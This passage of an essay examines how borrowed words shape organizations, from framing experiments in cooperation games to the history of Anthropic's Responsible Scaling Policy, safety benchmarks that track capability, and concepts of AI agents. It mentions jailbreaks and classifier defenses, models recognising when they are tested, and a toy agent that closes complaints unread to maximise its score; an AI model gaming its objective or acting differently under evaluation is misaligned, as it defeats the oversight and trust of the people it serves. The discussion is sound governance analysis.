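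Before the game, the researchers measured how much weight each person gave to other people's earnings. That weight predicted contributions best under the "Community" name and poorly under "Wall Street". The name seems to have affected how far people acted on values they already had.

*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the opposite of the original result. People played a repeated game in which some moved first and others followed, and they contributed more when it was labeled "Wall Street" than when it was labeled "Community". In another experiment that used the "Community" label, participants turned out to have a low opinion of their own community. The effect of a borrowed word depends on what its new users associate with it, which may differ from what the people who chose it associate with it.

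### What people want and what they expect

A label could change behavior by changing what people want. For example, someone in a Community Game may feel a stronger wish to help. It could also change what people expect of others, since someone who is happy to cooperate with a cooperator may defect for fear of being the only one cooperating. The difference matters for organizations because a word that changed only what people expect of their colleagues would leave their own aims unchanged.

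Ellingsen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2012) designed three experiments to separate these explanations. Their argument depends on a kind of person who is generous as long as the other player isn't ahead. Suppose both players earn $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns $4 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Our player values each dollar that the other player earns at 50 cents, but only when not earning less than the other player. The game then looks like this to our player:

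| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 + $1.50 = $4.50 | $0 |
| Defect | $4 + $0 = $4 | $1 + $0.50 = $1.50 |

The player now does best by matching the other player's choice. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 4.5*p*, and defecting is worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better whenever *p* is above 0.75. A label that raises the player's estimate of *p* from 70 to 80 percent changes the best choice from defecting to cooperating, even though the player is as generous as before.

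If labels work by changing expectations, they should have no effect when expectations don't matter. Ellingsen and colleagues had people play a single round of a "Community Game" or a "Stock Market Game" under different conditions. The dictator game is another test, because one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say.

| Version of the game | Could the name work through what players want? | Could it work through what they expect? | Effect of the name |
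|---|---|---|---|
| Both players choose at once | Yes | Yes | 18.5 points more cooperation under "Community" |
| A computer makes the other player's choice | Yes | No | None found |
| The second player sees the first player's choice | Yes | No | None found on the second player |
| Dictator game | Yes | No | None found |

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2013) found that the name of a dictator game made no difference to how much people gave. *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game* reports the same contrast in its title. Together these results are good evidence that a game's name mostly affects expectations. Ellingsen and colleagues acknowledge that their 2012 evidence is weaker because they compared simultaneous and sequential play across separate experiments instead of within one. Players' expectations may also be partly about what others want, because a player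 might expect others to feel more generous in a Community Game.

An effect on expectations can still last. If everyone starts out expecting cooperation, most people cooperate, and the next round confirms what they expected. This may be why the name mattered over ten rounds in Zurich but not in a single decision.

### Names for a situation and names for an act

The wording of a dictator game can affect generosity a great deal if it describes the choice itself. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) gave 567 Americans a choice between keeping 50 cents and letting a stranger have it, varying one word in the instructions. Only 5.0 percent chose the generous option when it was to "boost" the other person, compared with 29.5 percent when the selfish option was to "steal" from them. Expectations about the stranger's behavior cannot explain this difference, since the stranger had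 no choice to make.

A separate group of 221 people rated how right or wrong each act sounded, and their ratings followed much the same pattern as the choices. But most of the words made little difference. "Steal" stood out from all the others, while "take" and "give" produced similar results. The stake was also tiny, so a word might have changed fewer people's choices if the stake had been larger.

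*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews many such experiments and concludes that wording affects choices especially when it activates moral concerns. In *Rhetoric matters*, Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) propose that this happens because a description calls up a social norm, which then influences the choice. Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, suggest that people facing such a choice ask themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this. A word can help them answer by identifying the situation.

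Researchers can change how people see a task through wording without intending to. In *Mine, Ours or Yours*, students played a classroom dictator game under three sets of standard instructions that seemed to differ only in minor ways. Students gave the other person 52 percent on average when the wording led them to see the task as dividing something up, but 35 percent when it made the task look like a test of generosity.

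This suggests that the wording of a safety organization's forms may matter more than the organization's name. A release form might describe the same act as "waive the remaining tests" or "release an untested model", and a manager may be more reluctant to sign the second version.

### When a penalty changes the category

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, studied how the kind of decision people think they are making affects what they weigh. In the first two of their three studies, cooperation was lower among people who faced a weak penalty for failing to cooperate than among people who faced no penalty. A possible reason, based on the second study, is that participants were more likely to see the choice as a business decision when there was a penalty and as an ethical decision when there was none.

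A person who sees the choice as a business decision weighs the cost of cooperating against the penalty for defecting and the chance of getting caught. If cooperating costs $100 and the expected penalty is $10, defecting looks sensible. Without a penalty, the person has nothing to calculate and is left to consider what is right.

The experimenters varied a penalty and didn't test wording, so the studies support the claim that categories affect decisions but don't show that a new name alone could change the category. They do suggest that borrowed vocabulary has more effect when it comes with a penalty. For a very large AI company, the fines in California's SB 53 might be a weak penalty, and its managers could come to treat a violation of their own safety framework as an expense. Publicity and the threat of stricter laws, which the participants in the experiments didn't face, would discourage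 this.

### Takeovers and diversity

Researchers have also tracked the use of words in real organizations over many years. These studies are closer to AI safety than games are, but it is much harder to tell from them what caused what.

*From Ambushes to Golden Parachutes* (Paul Hirsch, 1986) traces the language of hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. American executives first treated such buyers as disreputable outsiders and described them as pirates and raiders. Established companies later adopted the practice, and the vocabulary grew. A "white knight" was a friendlier buyer who rescued the target, and a "golden parachute" was a large payment to an executive who lost a job in the takeover.

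Hirsch argued that this language helped people make sense of takeovers and accept them as a normal part of business. The parachute is an example of the chain, since it names a remedy that a lawyer can write into a contract. But takeovers also spread because they made money and because respectable companies and banks joined in, and those companies had their own reasons to prefer kinder words. We therefore can't tell from this history whether the language helped takeovers spread or followed their spread.

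"Diversity" is a closer parallel, because it entered organizations that already had a goal and a vocabulary to describe it. American civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Lauren Edelman, Sally Riggs Fuller and Iona Mara-Drita (2001) found that managers writing about diversity extended the term to many other differences between people. The researchers argued that this separated the idea from civil rights. People who hear "diversity" may think of a team whose members think differently and a training course, instead of the wronged person and legal remedy that "discrimination" calls to mind.

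Plitmann, in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard*, disagrees about where the change came from, and argues that managers sincerely adopted an idea the courts had already made broad, rather than weakening a strong legal idea themselves. In *Bakke*, a 1978 case about medical school admissions, Justice Lewis Powell rejected making up for society's past discrimination as a reason to consider race. His opinion allowed universities to consider race for the sake of a diverse student body, but only as one factor among several. In 2007 Chief Justice John Roberts gave foreign travel and fluency in several languages as examples of such factors.

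If Plitmann is right, "diversity" spread partly because it was the legally safe reason to give, and the law shaped both the word and the goal. Someone who looked only at company documents would see the vocabulary change before the programs did, and might wrongly conclude that the new vocabulary changed the programs.

### Three thousand law offices

Modupe Akinola and colleagues (2024) compared the diversity statements and staff of about 3,000 American law offices from 2010 to 2019, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Definition of Diversity Expands, Hiring of Racial Minorities Stalls*. Over that period, 83 percent added categories that discrimination law doesn't cover, such as communication style, perspective and personality. In general, each added category was associated with a significantly lower percentage of lawyers from racial minorities. The researchers found no such pattern for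 women.

One explanation that fits the chain well is that a firm looking for many kinds of difference gives less attention to each, and can report success without hiring anyone from a racial minority. The researchers also mention a less charitable possibility, that the hiring failure came first and firms that had failed to hire racial minorities then broadened their statements so that they could meet their goals in some other way.

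A third factor could also have caused both. For example, large firms with big personnel departments may write longer statements and recruit from a few law schools with few minority students. Broad statements may also be more fashionable in cities with fewer minority applicants. Nobody assigned the statements at random, so the study cannot rule out every such difference.

Women's share of lawyers at firms rose from 32.69 percent in 2010 to 36.33 percent in 2019. If a broader definition simply spread attention more thinly, their share should have fallen too. Firms may already have had so many women applicants that the wording no longer mattered, or the cause may have been something that affected only the hiring of racial minorities.

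Dates would help decide between these explanations. Many American firms choose their new lawyers from summer programs for students, a year or more before those lawyers start work. If a firm's share of minority lawyers fell within months of broadening its statement, the firm had probably made the relevant hiring decisions under the old statement. A fall that began two or three years later would fit better with the new wording having had an effect.

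The evidence is better for the later links, from jobs and measures to results. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared what happened after American employers introduced different diversity practices. As Plitmann recounts, diversity training and evaluations were the least effective at increasing the share of Black employees in management. On average, the odds that a manager was a Black woman fell by 7 percent after a company introduced training. Companies did better when they made a particular manager or task force responsible for hiring and promotion.

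Kalev and colleagues argue that their statistical models support causal claims, though employers chose their own practices. The practices all had much the same label, but their results differed according to whether someone was responsible for the outcome. Similarly, companies with government contracts improved while the Department of Labor was reviewing their compliance, and the gains declined after the Reagan administration cut enforcement.

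### What to expect of a safety organization

The evidence is stronger for the first and last steps of this process than for the middle ones. Experiments show that a word can change how people understand a choice and what they expect of others, although the effect varies a lot and sometimes disappears. Kerr's account of insurance clerks and the research on diversity practices show that measures, and the people responsible for them, affect results. There is much less evidence that a category leads to a remedy, or a remedy to a new job or budget. Support for those steps comes mainly from theory and from histories such as Hirsch's, in which the words and the practice changed together.

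The size of the laboratory effects is also a poor guide to their size in safety organizations. The players were strangers making quick choices for small sums. Safety researchers know their subject and argue about its terms, so they may be harder to sway. But a job title can affect who applies over many years, and a seven-round game is too short to detect that.

The experiments suggest that a name should matter most when staff have to act without knowing what their colleagues will do. For example, a tester may have found a problem that would delay a launch, but be willing to report it only if others seem likely to back the report. Calling the meeting a "safety review" or a "launch readiness review" might determine whether the tester reports it. If everyone at the company remembers that managers upheld the last three objections, the name should matter much less.

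A new word will probably also have little effect if jobs and measures stay the same, as in decoupling. If the company appoints someone to be responsible for the result, the work will probably change, but the appointment might have had the same effect under the old word.

A company could easily test whether a word affects which remedies and measures people think of, which is the least supported step in the argument that vocabulary changes an organization's goals. It could take 100 reports of false statements by its models, label each one "hallucination" for half its engineers and "deception" for the other half, and ask everyone to propose a remedy and a way to measure progress. If the two groups' proposals differed, that would be evidence that the word has an effect. If they were the same, a later shift in the company's work would more likely have come from its budget, its customers or the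 people it hired.

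## Scaling: how a growth term became the name of a safety policy

In machine learning, to scale a model is to train a larger version on more data with more computing power, or "compute". In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the results of doing so were surprisingly regular. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss of each one, which is a number for how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. If model size and data grew along with compute, the loss *L* fell as a power of the compute *C*:

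*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21 percent. The gains are small for the money, but a company can forecast them before spending it. The curve doesn't show which new abilities will come with a lower loss, so a company can't use it to predict whether its next model will help someone grow a dangerous virus.

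In business, to scale is to grow, preferably with sales rising faster than costs. Investors look for companies that "can scale", and a young company that does is called a "scale-up". Neither this meaning nor the technical one, making models larger, includes a stopping point. At an AI company the two support each other, because larger models attract customers, whose payments help buy the compute for still larger models.

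### Anthropic's first policy

People who already used the word "scaling" every day brought it into AI safety. Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, their co-author on the 2020 paper, helped found Anthropic in 2021. McCandlish and then Kaplan served as its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees compliance with the company's safety policy.

That policy grew out of work by METR, then called ARC Evals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, worked with ARC Evals in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. In a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

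Anthropic's RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling microbes.

| Level | In a laboratory | In Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate illness | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker |
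| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree |
| 4 | Often fatal microbes, such as Ebola, which staff handle in sealed suits or cabinets | Left for Anthropic to define later |

Under the laboratory system, nobody brings in a microbe until the right room exists. Anthropic's version was a commitment to pause if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time. But a laboratory can look up tuberculosis in a list before ordering a sample, whereas an AI company creates the hazard itself and learns its level by testing it. Engineers also know how to build a room for Ebola, while nobody knew what protections a level 4 model would need.

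The 2023 policy borrowed a measure along with the word "scaling". It required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms, and at least every three months. The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be short of the danger line with six times the effective compute. These rules treat danger as rising along a curve, as performance does in the 2020 paper.

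In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

### The dispute over the name

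Some safety researchers disliked the name from the start. James Payor wrote on Twitter that "AGI Scaling Policy" would be more honest. He thought the official name implied that responsible scaling was possible and that there was no reason to just stop, and that these assumptions would make it harder to coordinate a halt.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed with Payor in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 written conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Habryka thought the name also suggested that acting responsibly depended mainly on the speed of scaling. He proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. A company would say when it would stop and when it would start again, and outsiders could criticize those conditions without first accepting that the policy was responsible.

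Greenblatt conceded that the official name implied false things and that Habryka's was better, though Habryka's left out the protections a company might add instead of pausing. He didn't think the official name did much harm, but said he might be underestimating the importance of names. He cared more that a written policy existed, because outsiders can then argue that it is inadequate, and employees can object more easily if they can point to a promise their company made.

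Habryka also expected companies to avoid committing to anything real if everyone treated an RSP as a promise that a company couldn't take back. He saw the missing level 4 as an early example, a promise to make the most important decisions later. Greenblatt estimated about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would specify tests and some concrete protections for level 4 within two years, provided that no model reached level 3 first. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025, which voided the forecast.

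Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, objected to the contents of RSPs as well as the name. He compared them with ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, under which an organization first decides how much risk it will accept and then looks systematically for anything that could exceed that level. Campos found neither step in the RSPs. Anthropic's policy listed dangerous capabilities but set no maximum acceptable probability of disaster. By contrast, American regulators expect a nuclear reactor's design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year.

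He suggested the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and thought "catastrophic scaling" would be a fairer description if nobody could rule out a 1 percent chance of human extinction. ISO 31000 lists not starting or not continuing an activity as one of the standard ways to deal with a risk, so a manager trained in that vocabulary would count stopping among the options from the beginning.

ISO 31000 lets an organization set its own risk limits in light of its objectives, so a company that wanted to scale could have set a generous limit and complied. This weakens the comparison as a criticism. Campos acknowledged that experts from other industries considered the ISO standards weak. His point about the missing number is stronger, because a company can't clearly exceed a risk limit it never stated.

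Karnofsky has since confirmed part of what the critics inferred from the name. He wrote in February 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. He wanted them to push companies to develop protections quickly, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He didn't want a cautious company to slow down alone while others went ahead. So "scaling" described the intentions of at least one of the policy's designers fairly accurately, though pausing was a stated goal and many readers thought it guided the policy in practice.

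### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's account is also the best evidence of how the policy affected people's work. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to concentrate on the RSP, started pushing for a rewrite the following month and led the drafting of version 3.0. He helped design both the policy he criticizes and the one he defends, so he has reason to describe the old one as useful enough to justify having such a policy but flawed enough to need rewriting. But he saw things that outsiders didn't, and he takes some of the blame himself.

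Karnofsky's main success story concerns jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Level 3 required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have become as good at this without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

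Engineers also had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the companies that resell the models to run the same filters. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. The public goal gave them a shared priority, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met with them regularly to pursue it.

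This is unusually direct testimony about the middle of the chain from word to reward, where evidence is scarce. The level 3 category and the requirement attached to it led to a remedy and to meetings with someone responsible for the result. The word "scaling" had little to do with this, since the same requirement under Campos's name would presumably have produced the same filters.

Karnofsky is much less sure that the effort was worth it. More than nine months after activating the level 3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high, despite paying for a large randomized trial. It couldn't make a good case that the risk was low either.

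On security, Karnofsky describes something closer to goal displacement. Level 3 called for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, particularly limits on how fast data could leave its network, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks.

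Staff disagreed about what the level meant. Some thought Anthropic was trying to stop skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated level 3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard, but kept the level's name and number.

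The higher levels had a worse effect. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would need protections against government-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build those within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

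Outsiders can check part of this against the dates. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the threshold. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do while the question was so close.

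### Safety scores that rise with scale

Karnofsky doesn't discuss this, but jailbreak resistance was a sensible target because it doesn't reliably improve as models grow. Many other measures of safety do, so a company can appear to make progress on safety merely by scaling.

Richard Ren and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024. They combined the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score for each model. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of test results that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with this score.

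Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities, and also rose with the compute used in training. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, was one of these benchmarks. A company that had only trained a larger model could have reported its better score as a safety achievement, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". Resistance to jailbreaks was much less closely related to capability, and more capable models were rated more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

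A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something useful. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. But it is a mistake to credit the safety team for the higher scores, or to conclude that safety research needs no separate budget because the scores are rising anyway. The models in the study are now well out of date, and newer ones could show different correlations.

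Another difficulty is that models can notice when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. If so, a rising score might show that the model has become better at recognizing tests.

Comparing safeguards with real attackers avoids some of these problems. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding as many serious jailbreaks internally as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this standard gets harder to meet as outside attackers improve. However, Anthropic still set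 the goal and judged the result itself.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24, 2026. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, compared it with earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that the company had previously called the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections. This implied a pause if the protections weren't ready. The new version removed that language.

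There had always been an exception, and Anthropic had already widened it once.

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set up the safety levels and the commitment to pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the exception to cover a rival that passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections |
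| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the threshold for automating AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from level 3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; separated company plans from recommendations to the industry; added Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit |

Karnofsky explains the new structure by saying that the old levels were meant to serve three purposes at once. The company used them to tell the world what safe AI would require, to provide a framework for assessing its own risks, and to set targets for its staff. Version 3.0 has a separate document or section for each purpose.

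The first is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Protection against theft by the best-resourced governments moved into this set. The company's own plans are more modest and include keeping its level 3 protections. It also promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's protections if they work better and cost about the same.

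Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment and other work. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable. They aren't hard commitments, and the company publicly grades its own progress.

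Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for the goals on the Roadmap. Either would have given outsiders a much better view of its operative goals than another list of intentions.

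They are also concerned that the companies that followed Anthropic's lead in 2023 and 2024 will now copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, has been in force since July 8, 2026. It keeps the safety levels mainly as a label for the level 3 protections and as the subject of an appendix. For more dangerous models, its recommendations are that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, which is closer to a safety case than to a biosafety level. Anthropic has thus largely replaced the vocabulary it borrowed from laboratories with vocabulary from nuclear power and railways, but has kept the policy's 2023 title.

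### The word, the levels or the competition

The policy had "scaling" in its title both when Anthropic promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise, which is a good reason to doubt that the word explains the rewrite. The word could still have had a slow influence, for instance by making a pause seem like a failure of the policy instead of one of its normal results. Internal drafts from 2023 might show whether anyone argued for a stricter rule and lost because it didn't suit a policy about scaling.

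OpenAI is a useful comparison because its Preparedness Framework has no growth term in its title. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework to allow changes to its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, responding to the same competitors, allowed the same exception despite using different terms, and OpenAI did so before Anthropic dropped its pause.

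Anthropic's own explanation is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do useful safety research. A company has an obvious interest in believing this, but Karnofsky is more pessimistic than he would need to be if he were just looking for an excuse. He thinks some developers close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't expect better coordination between companies to solve the problem.

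But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023. The difference by 2026 was that the next thresholds were closer. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, and the protections they had promised were nowhere near ready, so the promise to pause, easily made in 2023, was becoming hard to keep.

The level system helps explain why Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Competition alone doesn't explain it, since Anthropic could have kept the old text and used the exception when the time came. So much depended on declaring that a model had crossed a threshold that the people who had to decide came under commercial pressure. A biosafety officer faces less of this pressure, since reclassifying a microbe rarely threatens to shut down the laboratory's main business.

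Karnofsky adds that the levels relied on a clear line between safe and dangerous models. Instead, he found a wide gray zone in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince anyone that it is high. He expects that a company that paused there would look alarmist and its rivals would carry on.

Competition therefore best explains why the company dropped the pause, and the levels best explain the shape of what replaced it. The word "scaling" explains much less than either. This ranking relies heavily on one participant's account. A former employee who had wanted to keep the commitment might disagree, perhaps saying that the levels worked as intended and the company changed them when they began to hurt it.

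### A threshold met, and a change of vocabulary

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once honesty no longer triggered a pause. The threshold for automating AI research provided an early test in November 2026. Anthropic meets this threshold if, for example, it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

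The policy illustrates this with a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

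On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the filing as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the filing describes a trend across models, while the earlier judgment covers only Mythos 5.2.

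Under the old policy, a very similar finding would have triggered the pause provision. The new one calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed reports. Anthropic made the declaration once it had lighter consequences, which fits Karnofsky's prediction. But the models had also improved a great deal since February. And a company selling shares can be sued for omitting information that investors ought to know, which may have encouraged candor more than any change to the RSP.

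METR, which had helped to invent RSPs, was by then checking Anthropic's figures. According to Zinner, it calculated that the company's unredacted August report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR could share its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

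Meanwhile Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had begun to use a different word, "pace". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

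*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

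A delay to training is strong evidence of an operative goal. It also suggests that Anthropic can slow down without a binding promise, since the company had withdrawn its promise nine months earlier. But the company can make a voluntary delay as short as it likes.

Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer almost too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the start of self-improvement and some dangerous level of ability.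 The waiting periods would then total 84 days. Amodei describes them only as a first small step.

It is too early to say whether "pacing" changed anything or only named a decision that Anthropic's leaders had already made. Amodei attributed the September essay partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer, which suggests that the concern came before the word. But the term has already entered the company's plans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October addition to the Roadmap, under which Anthropic will write a policy framework on the speed of AI research, separate from its safeguards for individual models.

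## Agents: from a model of rational choice to a product category

The word "agent" has changed meaning more than "scaling" has. Economists and AI researchers use it for anything that chooses between actions. Lawyers, and economists who study contracts, use it for someone who acts on another person's behalf. Software companies now use it for a type of product. These meanings overlap, but each suggests a different main problem, so two people who work on "agent safety" may be doing unrelated jobs.

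### Choosing the best action

In economics, a rational agent has consistent preferences and chooses whatever it expects to satisfy them best. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organized their standard AI textbook, first published in 1995, around agents of this kind. Such an agent gives each possible action *a* a score, its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible outcome, and *P*(*s* | *a*) is its probability if the agent takes action *a*. *U*(*s*) is the outcome's utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's own standard. Σₛ means summing over all possible outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

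Suppose a bank builds a system of this kind to handle complaints and gives it a utility of 1 for each complaint it closes and 0 for each one it leaves open. Investigating a complaint properly solves and closes it 70 percent of the time. Closing it unread always works. The expected utilities are 0.7 and 1, so the system closes every complaint unread. It has calculated correctly, but the bank gave it the wrong objective.

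The bank could change the utility of closing an unsolved complaint to −1. If 10 percent of complaints solve themselves, closing one unread has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the system investigates. But the bank has to think of every such loophole in advance.

If agents work like this, the central safety problem is specifying the right objective. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) finds that formal work in AI safety often borrows from mechanism design, including its practice of starting with objectives and its assumption that agents are perfectly rational. Mechanism design is a branch of game theory in which a designer chooses an outcome and then sets up incentives to produce it.

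This starting point can affect what researchers treat as urgent. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) discusses corrigibility, people's ability to step in and correct a system after they have built it. A system that had learned human preferences perfectly would hardly need correcting, so a researcher who hopes to build one may see corrigibility as a backup. An engineer who expects every objective to contain mistakes would start with the off switch. However, AI safety researchers have disagreed about this, so their shared vocabulary didn't settle their priorities.

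The formula is also a poor literal description of today's products. Developers train a language model on text and on judgments of its answers, rather than writing a utility function into it, and then have to find out how it behaves.

### Acting for someone else

In the principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent), who has separate interests and can do things the principal can't see. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and patients with surgeons.

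Suppose our bank hires a contractor to handle its complaints instead. Careful work costs the contractor $20 per complaint and solves 80 percent of them. Careless work costs nothing and solves 50 percent. The bank can't see how careful the contractor is, so it pays a bonus *b* for each solved complaint. The contractor earns an average of 0.8*b* − 20 per complaint from careful work and 0.5*b* from careless work, so careful work pays better only if *b* is above about $67. If the bank can count closed complaints but not solved ones, no bonus will help, for much the same reason that raises didn't help with Kerr's insurance clerks.

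On this view, safety means aligning incentives. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They argue that no contract covers every situation, and that human agents fill the gaps with the help of law, custom and shared expectations. An AI system with an incomplete objective has no such help unless someone builds it in.

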